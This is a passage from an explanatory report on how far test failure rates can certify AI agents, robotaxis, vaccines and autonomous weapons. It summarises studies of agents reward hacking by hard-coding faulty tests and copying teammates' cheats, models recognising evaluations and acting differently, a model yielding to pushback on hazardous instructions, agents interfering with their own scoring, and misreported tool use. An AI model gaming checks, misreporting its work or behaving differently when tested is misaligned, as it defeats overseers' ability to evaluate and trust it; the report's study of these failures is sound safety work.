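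On an ordinary day the answer usually comes promptly, so a test of one car at one dark signal would probably show only a short pause. During the power cut, so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that slow responses added to the congestion. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles.

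Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. This is plausible because human drivers were stuck too, but unlike Waymo's cars, they do not all wait for the same few remote workers. The company's low crash rate, even if accurate, does not measure this risk because it does not count a stationary car that blocks an ambulance.

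More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Reuters (2026) reported the next day, while the cause was still under investigation, that police blamed a "system failure". If the fault was in a network or a central server, the cars could have failed together even if they had run different driving software. An approver therefore has to look for everything the copies share, including services outside the model.

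### Whether different models fail independently

A company could buy agents from several suppliers so that they don't all fail together. This helps, but usually less than it would if the agents failed independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

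*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed an initial check were tested on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. The shared bugs came mostly from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification given to all the agents.

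Majority voting still worked fairly well. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a group of three that voted failed on an average of 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures at all. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

Studies of language models also find shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)* cites two studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more often than expected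 by chance.

Better models may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems (2026)*, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. A buyer who switches to better agents could therefore see fewer failures overall, but with a larger share of them occurring at the same time.

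The same problem affects automated grading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If the refund shop uses such a panel to grade its test, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

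### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a file with their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

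The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
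| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

An approver who tested these agents one at a time would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, and more such tests would only have made that figure more precise. After one accepted cheat in a shared file, the rate was more than ten times higher, even though the model and the rule against cheating were the same.

Agents sometimes cheated without a bad example to follow. In new teams with an empty shared file, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence. When the sentence was left out, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated. A tester who omits one line of the real instructions could therefore get a very different failure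 rate.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12%.

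Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence that cheating spreads than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random. If some problems were easier to cheat on, agents working on them would have cheated more and also had more cheating neighbours.

The effect varied between models. When GPT-4.1 agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of them cheated, up from 9% without it. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An approver cannot assume that a particular agent will pick up bad habits from others, but cannot find out whether it will by testing it alone.

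The habit also persisted less than the main result might suggest. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

All the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not complete, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is less clear how strongly cheating spreads in real deployments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents in recent incidents may have been looking for ways to cheat before other agents influenced them.

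If the refund shop's agents share a file of notes, the shop should test them as a team, because one bad entry can affect them all and they are not independent trials. Vaid's network experiment included 9,167 agents but only 12 networks, and it had little power to detect whether network layout affected the spread. The shop would need 299 separate teams without an outbreak to show with 95% confidence that cheating breaks out in fewer than 1% of teams. At 16 agents per team, that is 4,784 agents.

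## Changes after the test and monitoring after approval

People rely on a certificate after the tests behind it have ended, and whether the measured failure rate still holds depends on the transport assumption. OpenAI has checked how well that assumption works for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tools, and used the counts to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release.

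Over three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is useful for spotting trouble, but an approver with a fixed limit needs more precision. With errors that large, an agent that failed on 0.5% of test requests could fail on 1% to 2.5% of real ones, and the refund shop's limit is 1%. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the three models, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more useful where rates had changed, and were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates shifted by a factor of at least 1.5.

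Failure rates can change after a test because the tasks change, somebody updates the model or its tools, people adapt to the system, or the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

### When the tasks change

World events, seasons, new applications and newly connected tools change what people ask a chatbot to do. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may have caused some of this variation.

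When Williams and colleagues replaced the recent conversations with an older public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their predictions rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A shop should therefore test its agent on its newest requests and keep replacing them. If only the mix of requests changes, the shop can reweight its old results. But if it starts selling subscriptions, it has no results for cancelled subscriptions, so the agent needs new trials.

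### When the model or its tools change

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. This was a new kind of failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

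Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the software that runs ChatGPT, and little of it came from changes in what users asked. Without the software differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. A shop that connects its agent to a new order database could therefore see a very different failure rate, even with the same model and the same customers.

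The obvious precaution is to retest the agent after every update. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, an Institute for Defense Analyses guide to testing military AI, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) warn that a new component may directly affect only one other part of a system but indirectly affect everything downstream. They see no clear way to check for these effects thoroughly, cheaply and quickly. Repeated tests will also reject good agents. An agent with a steady failure rate of 0.1% fails the 299-trial test 26% of the time, so with monthly updates the shop would reject it about three times a year. With 473 trials and one allowed failure, the shop would reject it about once a year.

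The shop can learn more from each trial by running the old and new versions on the same requests. Suppose they get the same result on 990 of 1,000 requests. Of the other ten, the new version fails nine and the old version fails one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 1% of the time, so the update has probably made the agent worse. The comparison does not show whether the agent is still within its limit.

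### When people adapt

Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of requests and a clerk who checks its work catches 80% of the errors. Customers then see errors in 0.2% of requests. If the clerk comes to trust the agent and catches only 30%, the rate rises to 0.7%, although the agent has not changed.

Users also learn how to get an agent to do what it first refused. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control a simulated robot and receive hazardous instructions, such as pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid. If a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back, starting with a simple reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original instruction in 2 of 220 episodes and declined at first but then gave way in another 54. Its failure rate would be about 1% in a test without pushback, but about 25% among operators who had learned to insist. The two GPT models in the study never gave way, so a tester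 has to measure the effect of pushback for each model.

Opponents adapt fastest because they gain the most from adapting. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly opponents find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can respond. If fraudsters find a new trick every four weeks and the refund agent's supplier needs one week to block it, the agent is vulnerable a quarter of the time. If the supplier needs three weeks, that share rises to three-quarters, a difference that a single test result cannot show.

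### When the system recognises a test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, but EPA did not issue its first notice of violation until September 2015. Repeating the laboratory test would only have added to the cars' clean record, and the evidence came from measuring their emissions in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, with raising questions about the cars in 2014. A week after its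 notice, EPA said it would add screening for such software to its checks.

Volkswagen's software was designed to recognize tests, but a language model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had nine leading models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

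*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models, newer tests and more varied real conversations. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They also depend on which model wrote the transcripts, because every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use.

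Some tests are much easier to recognise than these averages suggest. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. The format often made the test recognisable, for example through an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The model's replies to real users' messages looked much more like ordinary use, which is a good reason to build tests from such messages.

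A model that recognises a test does not always act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour in response as separate questions. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference and the model suspected a test in half of all test runs, the measured failure rate would be about 32%, compared with 39% without suspicion. But the model may have been more suspicious in scenes where it would have been careful anyway. In one episode, it reasoned that the test probably called for the dangerous pour and went ahead with it.

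Experiments that alter a model's internal activations give better evidence of causation. Li and colleagues cite several in which changing the activations linked to test awareness also changed safety-related behaviour.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite test can rule out behaviour that begins only after approval. Agents have also interfered with their own scoring, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

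### Discounting evidence from another city

Insurers often have to set a price for one place using evidence from others, and they have a standard formula for combining the two. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies it to Waymo's driverless cars. The estimated crash rate for a city is

Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate, where Z = w/(w + K).

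Here w is the distance the cars have driven in that city. K is large if rates fluctuate a lot within each city, and small if the cities really differ from one another. Jang used 648 crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, counting every reported crash regardless of fault. The average over about 116 million miles was 5.6 crashes per million miles.

| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record (Z) | Combined estimate |
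|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of its estimate only after the cars have driven that far there. The formula lowers Austin's rate from 10.2 to 6.1. An insurer with many cities can accept that because errors in different cities tend to cancel out, but a regulator in Austin might reasonably give the 74 local crashes more weight.

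For cities where the cars have never driven, Jang gives more weight to data from cities with similar roads, traffic signals and numbers of pedestrians. The prediction for Boston relies mostly on data from San Francisco and is 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3. Miami's interval runs from 0.05 to 11.3, a factor of about 250, so the data from other cities do very little to narrow down Miami's crash rate.

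The central predictions look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles. This is probably because they leave out the effect of the current software. In Jang's model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the crash rate by about six. Jang treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk, but so few crashes involved other versions that the public data provide little evidence of how large the change is.

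It is also unclear whether accounting for similarity between cities improves predictions. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Treating all cities as identical gave very poor predictions, but a model that let cities differ and ignored their similarity did about as well as the full model. Simulations suggest that it would take about 12 cities to show an advantage from including similarity.

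A furniture shop could discount its supplier's record at other shops in the same way. Suppose K is 2,000 requests, the agent fails on 0.5% of requests elsewhere, and it has failed on ten of this shop's first 500, or 2%. The shop's own rate gets a weight of 500/2,500, or 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8%. This is a best guess, not an upper bound, so it does not show that the agent meets a 1% limit.

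### Releasing an agent in stages

If a test may not stay valid, the approver can make the approval provisional. In a staged release, the shop gives the agent a small number of real requests and allows more as the agent handles them without failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after n requests without a failure is about 3/n, so the shop can expect at most about 3m/n failures in the next stage of m requests.

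A shop that doubles the record at every stage therefore accepts up to three expected failures per stage, and it gets from 300 requests to 73,000, a year's work, in eight stages. If each stage adds a tenth to the record, the shop accepts up to 0.3 expected failures per stage but needs 58 stages. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the next stage should be more than a third smaller to keep expected failures within the same limit. An update or a new kind of customer also weakens the record, which is a reason to go back to a smaller stage.

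Stages can also differ in what the agent may do. Porter and colleagues propose treating autonomous weapons like junior doctors, who start with low-risk tasks under supervision. A fighter aircraft might first fly only reconnaissance while recording which targets it would have attacked. If its choices look sound, testers could let it attack with a human approving each attack. The refund agent could draft decisions on disputed requests while a clerk makes the real ones, and the shop could compare the two.

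Small stages will still miss problems that appear only at scale, such as the backlog of calls for remote help during San Francisco's power cut.

### How many failures occur before an alarm

Provisional approval works only if somebody notices when the failure rate rises. Suppose the rate doubles from one to two in 10,000 tasks, and the operator checks for this with Wald's sequential test, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the increase. Each failure doubles the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the original one, and about 6,900 successes cancel one failure. The operator raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 19.

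With an old rate of p₀ = 0.0001 and a new rate of p₁ = 0.0002, the average number of tasks before a decision is about

(0.95 ln 19 − 0.05 ln 19) / (p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) − (p₁ − p₀)) = 2.65/0.0000386 ≈ 69,000.

The numerator is the average amount of evidence the test needs, and the denominator is the average amount each task supplies. About 14 failures occur in 69,000 tasks at the new rate, compared with about seven at the old rate.

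The number of failures before the operator detects a rise in the failure rate depends on how large the rise is, proportionally, and hardly at all on how rare failures are. If the rate doubles from one to two in a million, detection takes about 14 failures, over 6.9 million tasks. It takes about 37 failures if the rate rises by half, but usually only two or three if it rises tenfold.

At 200 requests a day, a single shop would need about 11 months to process 69,000. If 1,000 such shops sent their results to one supplier, it would have that many in about eight hours. Pooling the reports gives a much earlier warning, but about 14 failures still occur either way.

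The supplier would also get more false alarms. When the test finds no change, the operator starts another round. A round takes about 86,000 tasks if the failure rate is steady, and has a 5% chance of ending in a false alarm. One shop would therefore get a false alarm about every 24 years, while the supplier would get one every nine days. The supplier could reduce the chance to 0.1% per round and get a false alarm about every 16 months, but about 33 failures would then occur before a real doubling of the failure rate set off the alarm. All these figures assume that a round begins just as the rate changes. If the rate changes in the middle of a round, earlier successes may delay the alarm.

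Customers rarely report every failure. If they report only a quarter, the operator needs four times as many tasks to collect the same evidence, and about 55 failures occur before the alarm. The share they report can also change. After a newspaper story about wrong refunds, more customers may check their bank statements and complain, and the operator cannot tell from the monitor whether the agent has become worse. Somebody then has to investigate the cases, which takes the kind of staff that the Pentagon's testing office has lost.

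### The RotaShield vaccine

Medicine has long used provisional approval, and the RotaShield vaccine is a clear example. It protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. US regulators licensed it in August 1998, and its manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 because it could cause intussusception, a rare condition in which part of the bowel folds into itself and causes a blockage.

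Trials before licensing had given a hint of the problem. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US public health agency CDC, 5 of 10,054 infants who received a rotavirus vaccine developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so only one or two would be expected among the roughly 10,000 vaccinated infants in the trials. Regulators could not have distinguished so few extra cases from chance, but the manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring.

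By July 7, 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports, 12 of them about infants who fell ill within a week of a dose. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 such cases after about 1.5 million doses, so the reports did not look alarming on their own. But doctors do not report every case, so investigators also searched for cases in Minnesota and in the records of a large health provider in California. In both places, the rate in the week after vaccination was about six times the normal rate in New York.

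Neither study was large enough to be conclusive, and the California result was compatible with no increase, but CDC still recommended a pause. The pause carried little risk because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. Larger investigations later confirmed the link.

The 1.5 million doses must have gone to at least 500,000 infants, since no infant received more than three. At one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, the vaccine had probably caused at least 50 to 100 cases before the pause, several times the 15 reported. Those 15 infants all recovered, but eight needed surgery.

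Withdrawal also left American children without a vaccine against rotavirus. When CDC withdrew its recommendation, it estimated that the virus put more than 50,000 of them in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review of the field, reports that new vaccines took eight more years of research to reach licensing.

The maker of one successor, RotaTeq, ran a trial with about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial's stopping rules, which were set in advance. A safety board compared the number of cases in the vaccine and placebo groups throughout the trial and could stop it if the vaccine group had significantly more. For example, the board could have stopped the trial if the first six cases had all been in the vaccine group, because a harmless vaccine would produce that split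 only 1.6% of the time.

In simulations of the rules, a vaccine with no added risk had a 6% chance of triggering a stop, and one that raised the risk sixfold was almost certain to trigger one. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance. The trial found a similar risk in both groups.

Even this trial was too small to detect a risk that was found later. *Childhood Intussusception*, a literature review, reports that later studies in some countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants with RotaTeq and another successor to RotaShield, about a tenth of RotaShield's risk. At that rate, less than one extra case would be expected among the trial's roughly 35,000 vaccinated infants. The World Health Organization continued to recommend both vaccines, so monitoring can also show that a newly discovered harm is small enough to accept.

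### Which harms monitoring can limit

Monitoring worked for RotaShield because doctors could recognise the harm, it usually appeared within days, and most infants recovered with prompt treatment. Each case affected one child, and health officials could quickly stop further vaccinations. Errors in refund amounts are similar because each is small, affects one customer and can be corrected. The table uses the average losses from the earlier example to show what 14 failures would cost the shop.

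| Kind of failure | Average loss per failure | Loss from 14 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | $15 | $210 |
| Wrong person paid | $120 | $1,680 |
| Customer database leaked | $200,000 | $2.8 million |

A sensible shop owner would switch the agent off after the first database leak rather than wait for 14. That would prevent a second leak but would not help the customers whose data are already public. At a rate of two leaks in a million requests, a shop would go about seven years on average before its first leak, so a long period without one would be weak evidence that the rate had not doubled.

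Even a low failure rate can become expensive when failures are discovered late. Suppose customers take three weeks to notice a wrong refund, during which the supplier's 1,000 shops handle 4.2 million requests. At a failure rate of two in 10,000, about 840 refunds go wrong in that time. If a faulty update reaches every copy at once and affects half of all requests, 2.1 million go wrong. Releasing updates in stages would reduce that number, provided each stage lasts longer than customers take to complain.

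The shop must also be able to withdraw the agent. If it has dismissed its clerks, nobody will handle refunds once the agent is switched off, so the owner will be tempted to explain away the warning signs. The agent should not be able to alter the records the shop uses to judge it. Someone should also check a random sample of finished cases, because some failures produce no complaint.

Monitoring is a poor defence against harms that are unacceptable even once, that people discover too late, or that affect every copy of the agent at the same time. For these harms, the shop needs limits that work from the first day, such as the access-control program around the refund agent.

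## Objections to approving a system on outcomes alone

Even if the refund agent passes a long, realistic test with a failure rate well within the limit, and the shop keeps monitoring it after release, some people would still object to approving a system this way. Their reason is that a failure rate describes thousands of cases together, while each decision affects a particular person. This objection matters little when a refund is $15 short, but much more when a system chooses whom to shoot or who gets a loan.

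### Duties that attach to each attack

The law of armed conflict sets no acceptable rate of unlawful attacks. The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military targets. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks that they should expect to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. Commanders must make both judgements for every attack, using what they know at the time.

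After someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The user does not know which target it will strike, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the user must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

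A weapon with a good test record can still be wrong to launch in a particular situation. Suppose a weapon attacks 95% of the enemy trucks it encounters and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for enemy ones. In a test with 500 trucks of each kind, it makes 480 strikes, and five of them, about 1%, hit civilians. If a commander then launches it over a road carrying ten enemy trucks and 1,000 trucks full of refugees, it will hit about ten of each, so roughly half its strikes will kill civilians. A commander who knows about the refugees has a decisive reason not to launch the weapon, but the 1% figure does not reflect it.

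Reweighting the test results would fix this example, as it did for the furniture shop. Proportionality is harder to handle that way. Destroying a radar just before an air raid may justify some risk to the people living next to it, but destroying it after the raid may not. A tester could not score either strike as a success or a failure without first making the legal judgement. People's status can also change within seconds. In the ICRC paper's example, the movements of a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may register on a sensor much like those of a soldier about to fire.

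### The Red Cross position and two kinds of predictability

The ICRC adopted its position on autonomous weapons on May 12, 2021, and it has three parts:

- States should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", whether because of their design or the way people use them.
- States should prohibit autonomous weapons that people design or use to apply force against human beings.
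- States should regulate all the others. They should limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations, for example to places without civilians. A human supervisor should be able to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The first part is about effects, so it does not require anyone to foresee a weapon's every movement. An outcome certificate predicts effects, but it would not help anyone understand or explain them, and the 2026 paper casts doubt on whether it would even count as adequate prediction. The paper discusses complex swarms and machine learning, including weapons whose performance people can predict only through "probability distributions". It says it is hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate what such a weapon will do, and concludes that the weapon would probably be unlawful in itself.

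*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability, which is how consistently a system performs compared with its past performance, from operational predictability, which is how well people can anticipate its individual actions in a particular deployment. A drone that recognises enemy radars correctly 99% of the time wherever it flies is technically very predictable. But if a commander sends it to search 100 square kilometres for six hours, nobody knows in advance which radar it will find or who will be standing beside it. More tests can improve the evidence for the 99% figure, but they would not help the commander predict who will be there.

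Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that a system's technical predictability depends partly on its surroundings and on how well its users understand it, so people cannot measure it once for all circumstances.

Defenders of outcome tests could rightly point out that armies already rely on probabilities. An artillery officer knows how widely shells scatter but not where the next one will land. The rule on proportionality is about expected harm, and the law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, not to be certain. Failure rates are therefore legitimate evidence for a commander to use, and the ICRC accepts this when it calls a weapon's reliability and accuracy critical to whether the weapon is lawful at all. But the artillery officer has chosen the target, so the statistics only have to cover how far a shell may miss it, while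 those for an autonomous weapon also have to cover what the target will be.

A stronger defence is to limit the system's use until the statistics cover what the commander needs to know. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* notes that limits on the task, the surroundings, the area and the time make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable. A gun that defends a warship from incoming missiles fires only at fast objects approaching the ship, usually with a sailor ready to stop it. If the captain has checked that no airliner is near, nearly everything the gun could hit is a lawful target, so its failure rate covers most of what the captain needs to know. This works much less well for a drone hunting people in a city, because no commander can check in advance who will have surrendered by the time it arrives. Realistic testing under the Pentagon's Directive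 3000.09 does not remove that difficulty.

### The UN talks after the November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

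The wording shows how little the members agreed on. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

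Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to seek them outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997.

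No treaty currently specifies what evidence a state must have before using an autonomous weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons under the existing rules, and states disagree about what those rules require.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

People have a related complaint about decisions that go against them. A woman refused a loan wants to know why, so that she can correct a mistake, change something or challenge the decision. She may not care that the bank's system is right 98% of the time.

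Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An online shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the list of high-risk uses.

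In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argued against putting explanation ahead of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both because patients who take them do better. London thinks AI systems in medicine should meet the same standard. Someone should show that a system is accurate at a specific task, and doctors should use it only for that task. Demanding an explainable system when a less explainable one is more accurate could harm patients.

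Doctors also have good reason to distrust explanations, because outcome statistics have shown that a treatment with a sensible rationale was killing patients. In the 1980s, they gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. But when researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo in a trial of about 1,450 patients, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, against 3.0% of those on the placebo.

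London's argument is persuasive for treatments, but it doesn't transfer easily to loans. A patient and a doctor want the same outcome, and the patient can decline. A bank counts a loan as a failure if the borrower doesn't repay. Suppose it lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 3% of the borrowers default. Perhaps 100 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have repaid, but because they never got a loan, the bank's records don't show their rejections as mistakes. The bank could estimate how many there are by lending to a few rejected applicants at random. If it doesn't, an applicant who can see the reasons for a rejection and dispute them may be the only person able to discover the error.

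However, an agent's own account of its reasons is poor evidence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. An explanation is therefore useful only if somebody can check it without trusting the agent. A customer who is told "you returned the shoes after 45 days and the limit is 30", for example, can check the receipt. When a decision rests on rules like this, the shop can offer both a low failure rate and a reason. The conflict London describes arises when no such rule exists, such as when a system detects a tumour in a scan from patterns no radiologist can describe. Accuracy matters more in those cases, but a patient should still be able to get a second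 opinion.

### A better average can harm different people

An agent can reduce the total number of errors while making some people worse off. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 requests a year, 9,000 from customers writing in their first language and 1,000 from customers writing in a second. The clerks make mistakes on 1% of requests from each group. The agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks with the first group and more with the second.

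| | Clerks handle everything | Agent handles everything | Agent for first-language requests, clerks for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, first-language customers | 90 | 36 | 36 |
| Errors, second-language customers | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| All errors | 100 | 66 | 46 |

Switching entirely to the agent cuts the overall error rate by a third, to 0.66%, which is within a 1% limit. But it triples the error rate for second-language customers, from 1% to 3% of their requests. They could fairly object to getting more errors so that everybody else gets fewer.

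A strict rule against making anyone worse off would be a bad answer, because nearly every improvement harms somebody. Rotavirus vaccines cause bowel blockages in a few infants who might otherwise have stayed healthy. Parents can accept this because nobody knows before vaccination which infants will be harmed, and the vaccine lowers each infant's overall risk. Second-language customers, however, can tell in advance that the agent makes their own odds worse.

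The shop doesn't have to choose between the first two columns of the table, because sending second-language requests to the clerks produces the fewest errors and leaves neither group worse off. But the shop will only find this option if it measures the groups separately. An agent that fails on 3% of second-language requests has about a 0.01% chance of passing 299 trials on those requests without a failure, so a separate test would almost certainly expose the problem. Testing every group separately soon becomes expensive, though, especially as people belong to several groups at once. The shop also has to be able to recognise the groups, and sorting customers by language may cause legal problems.

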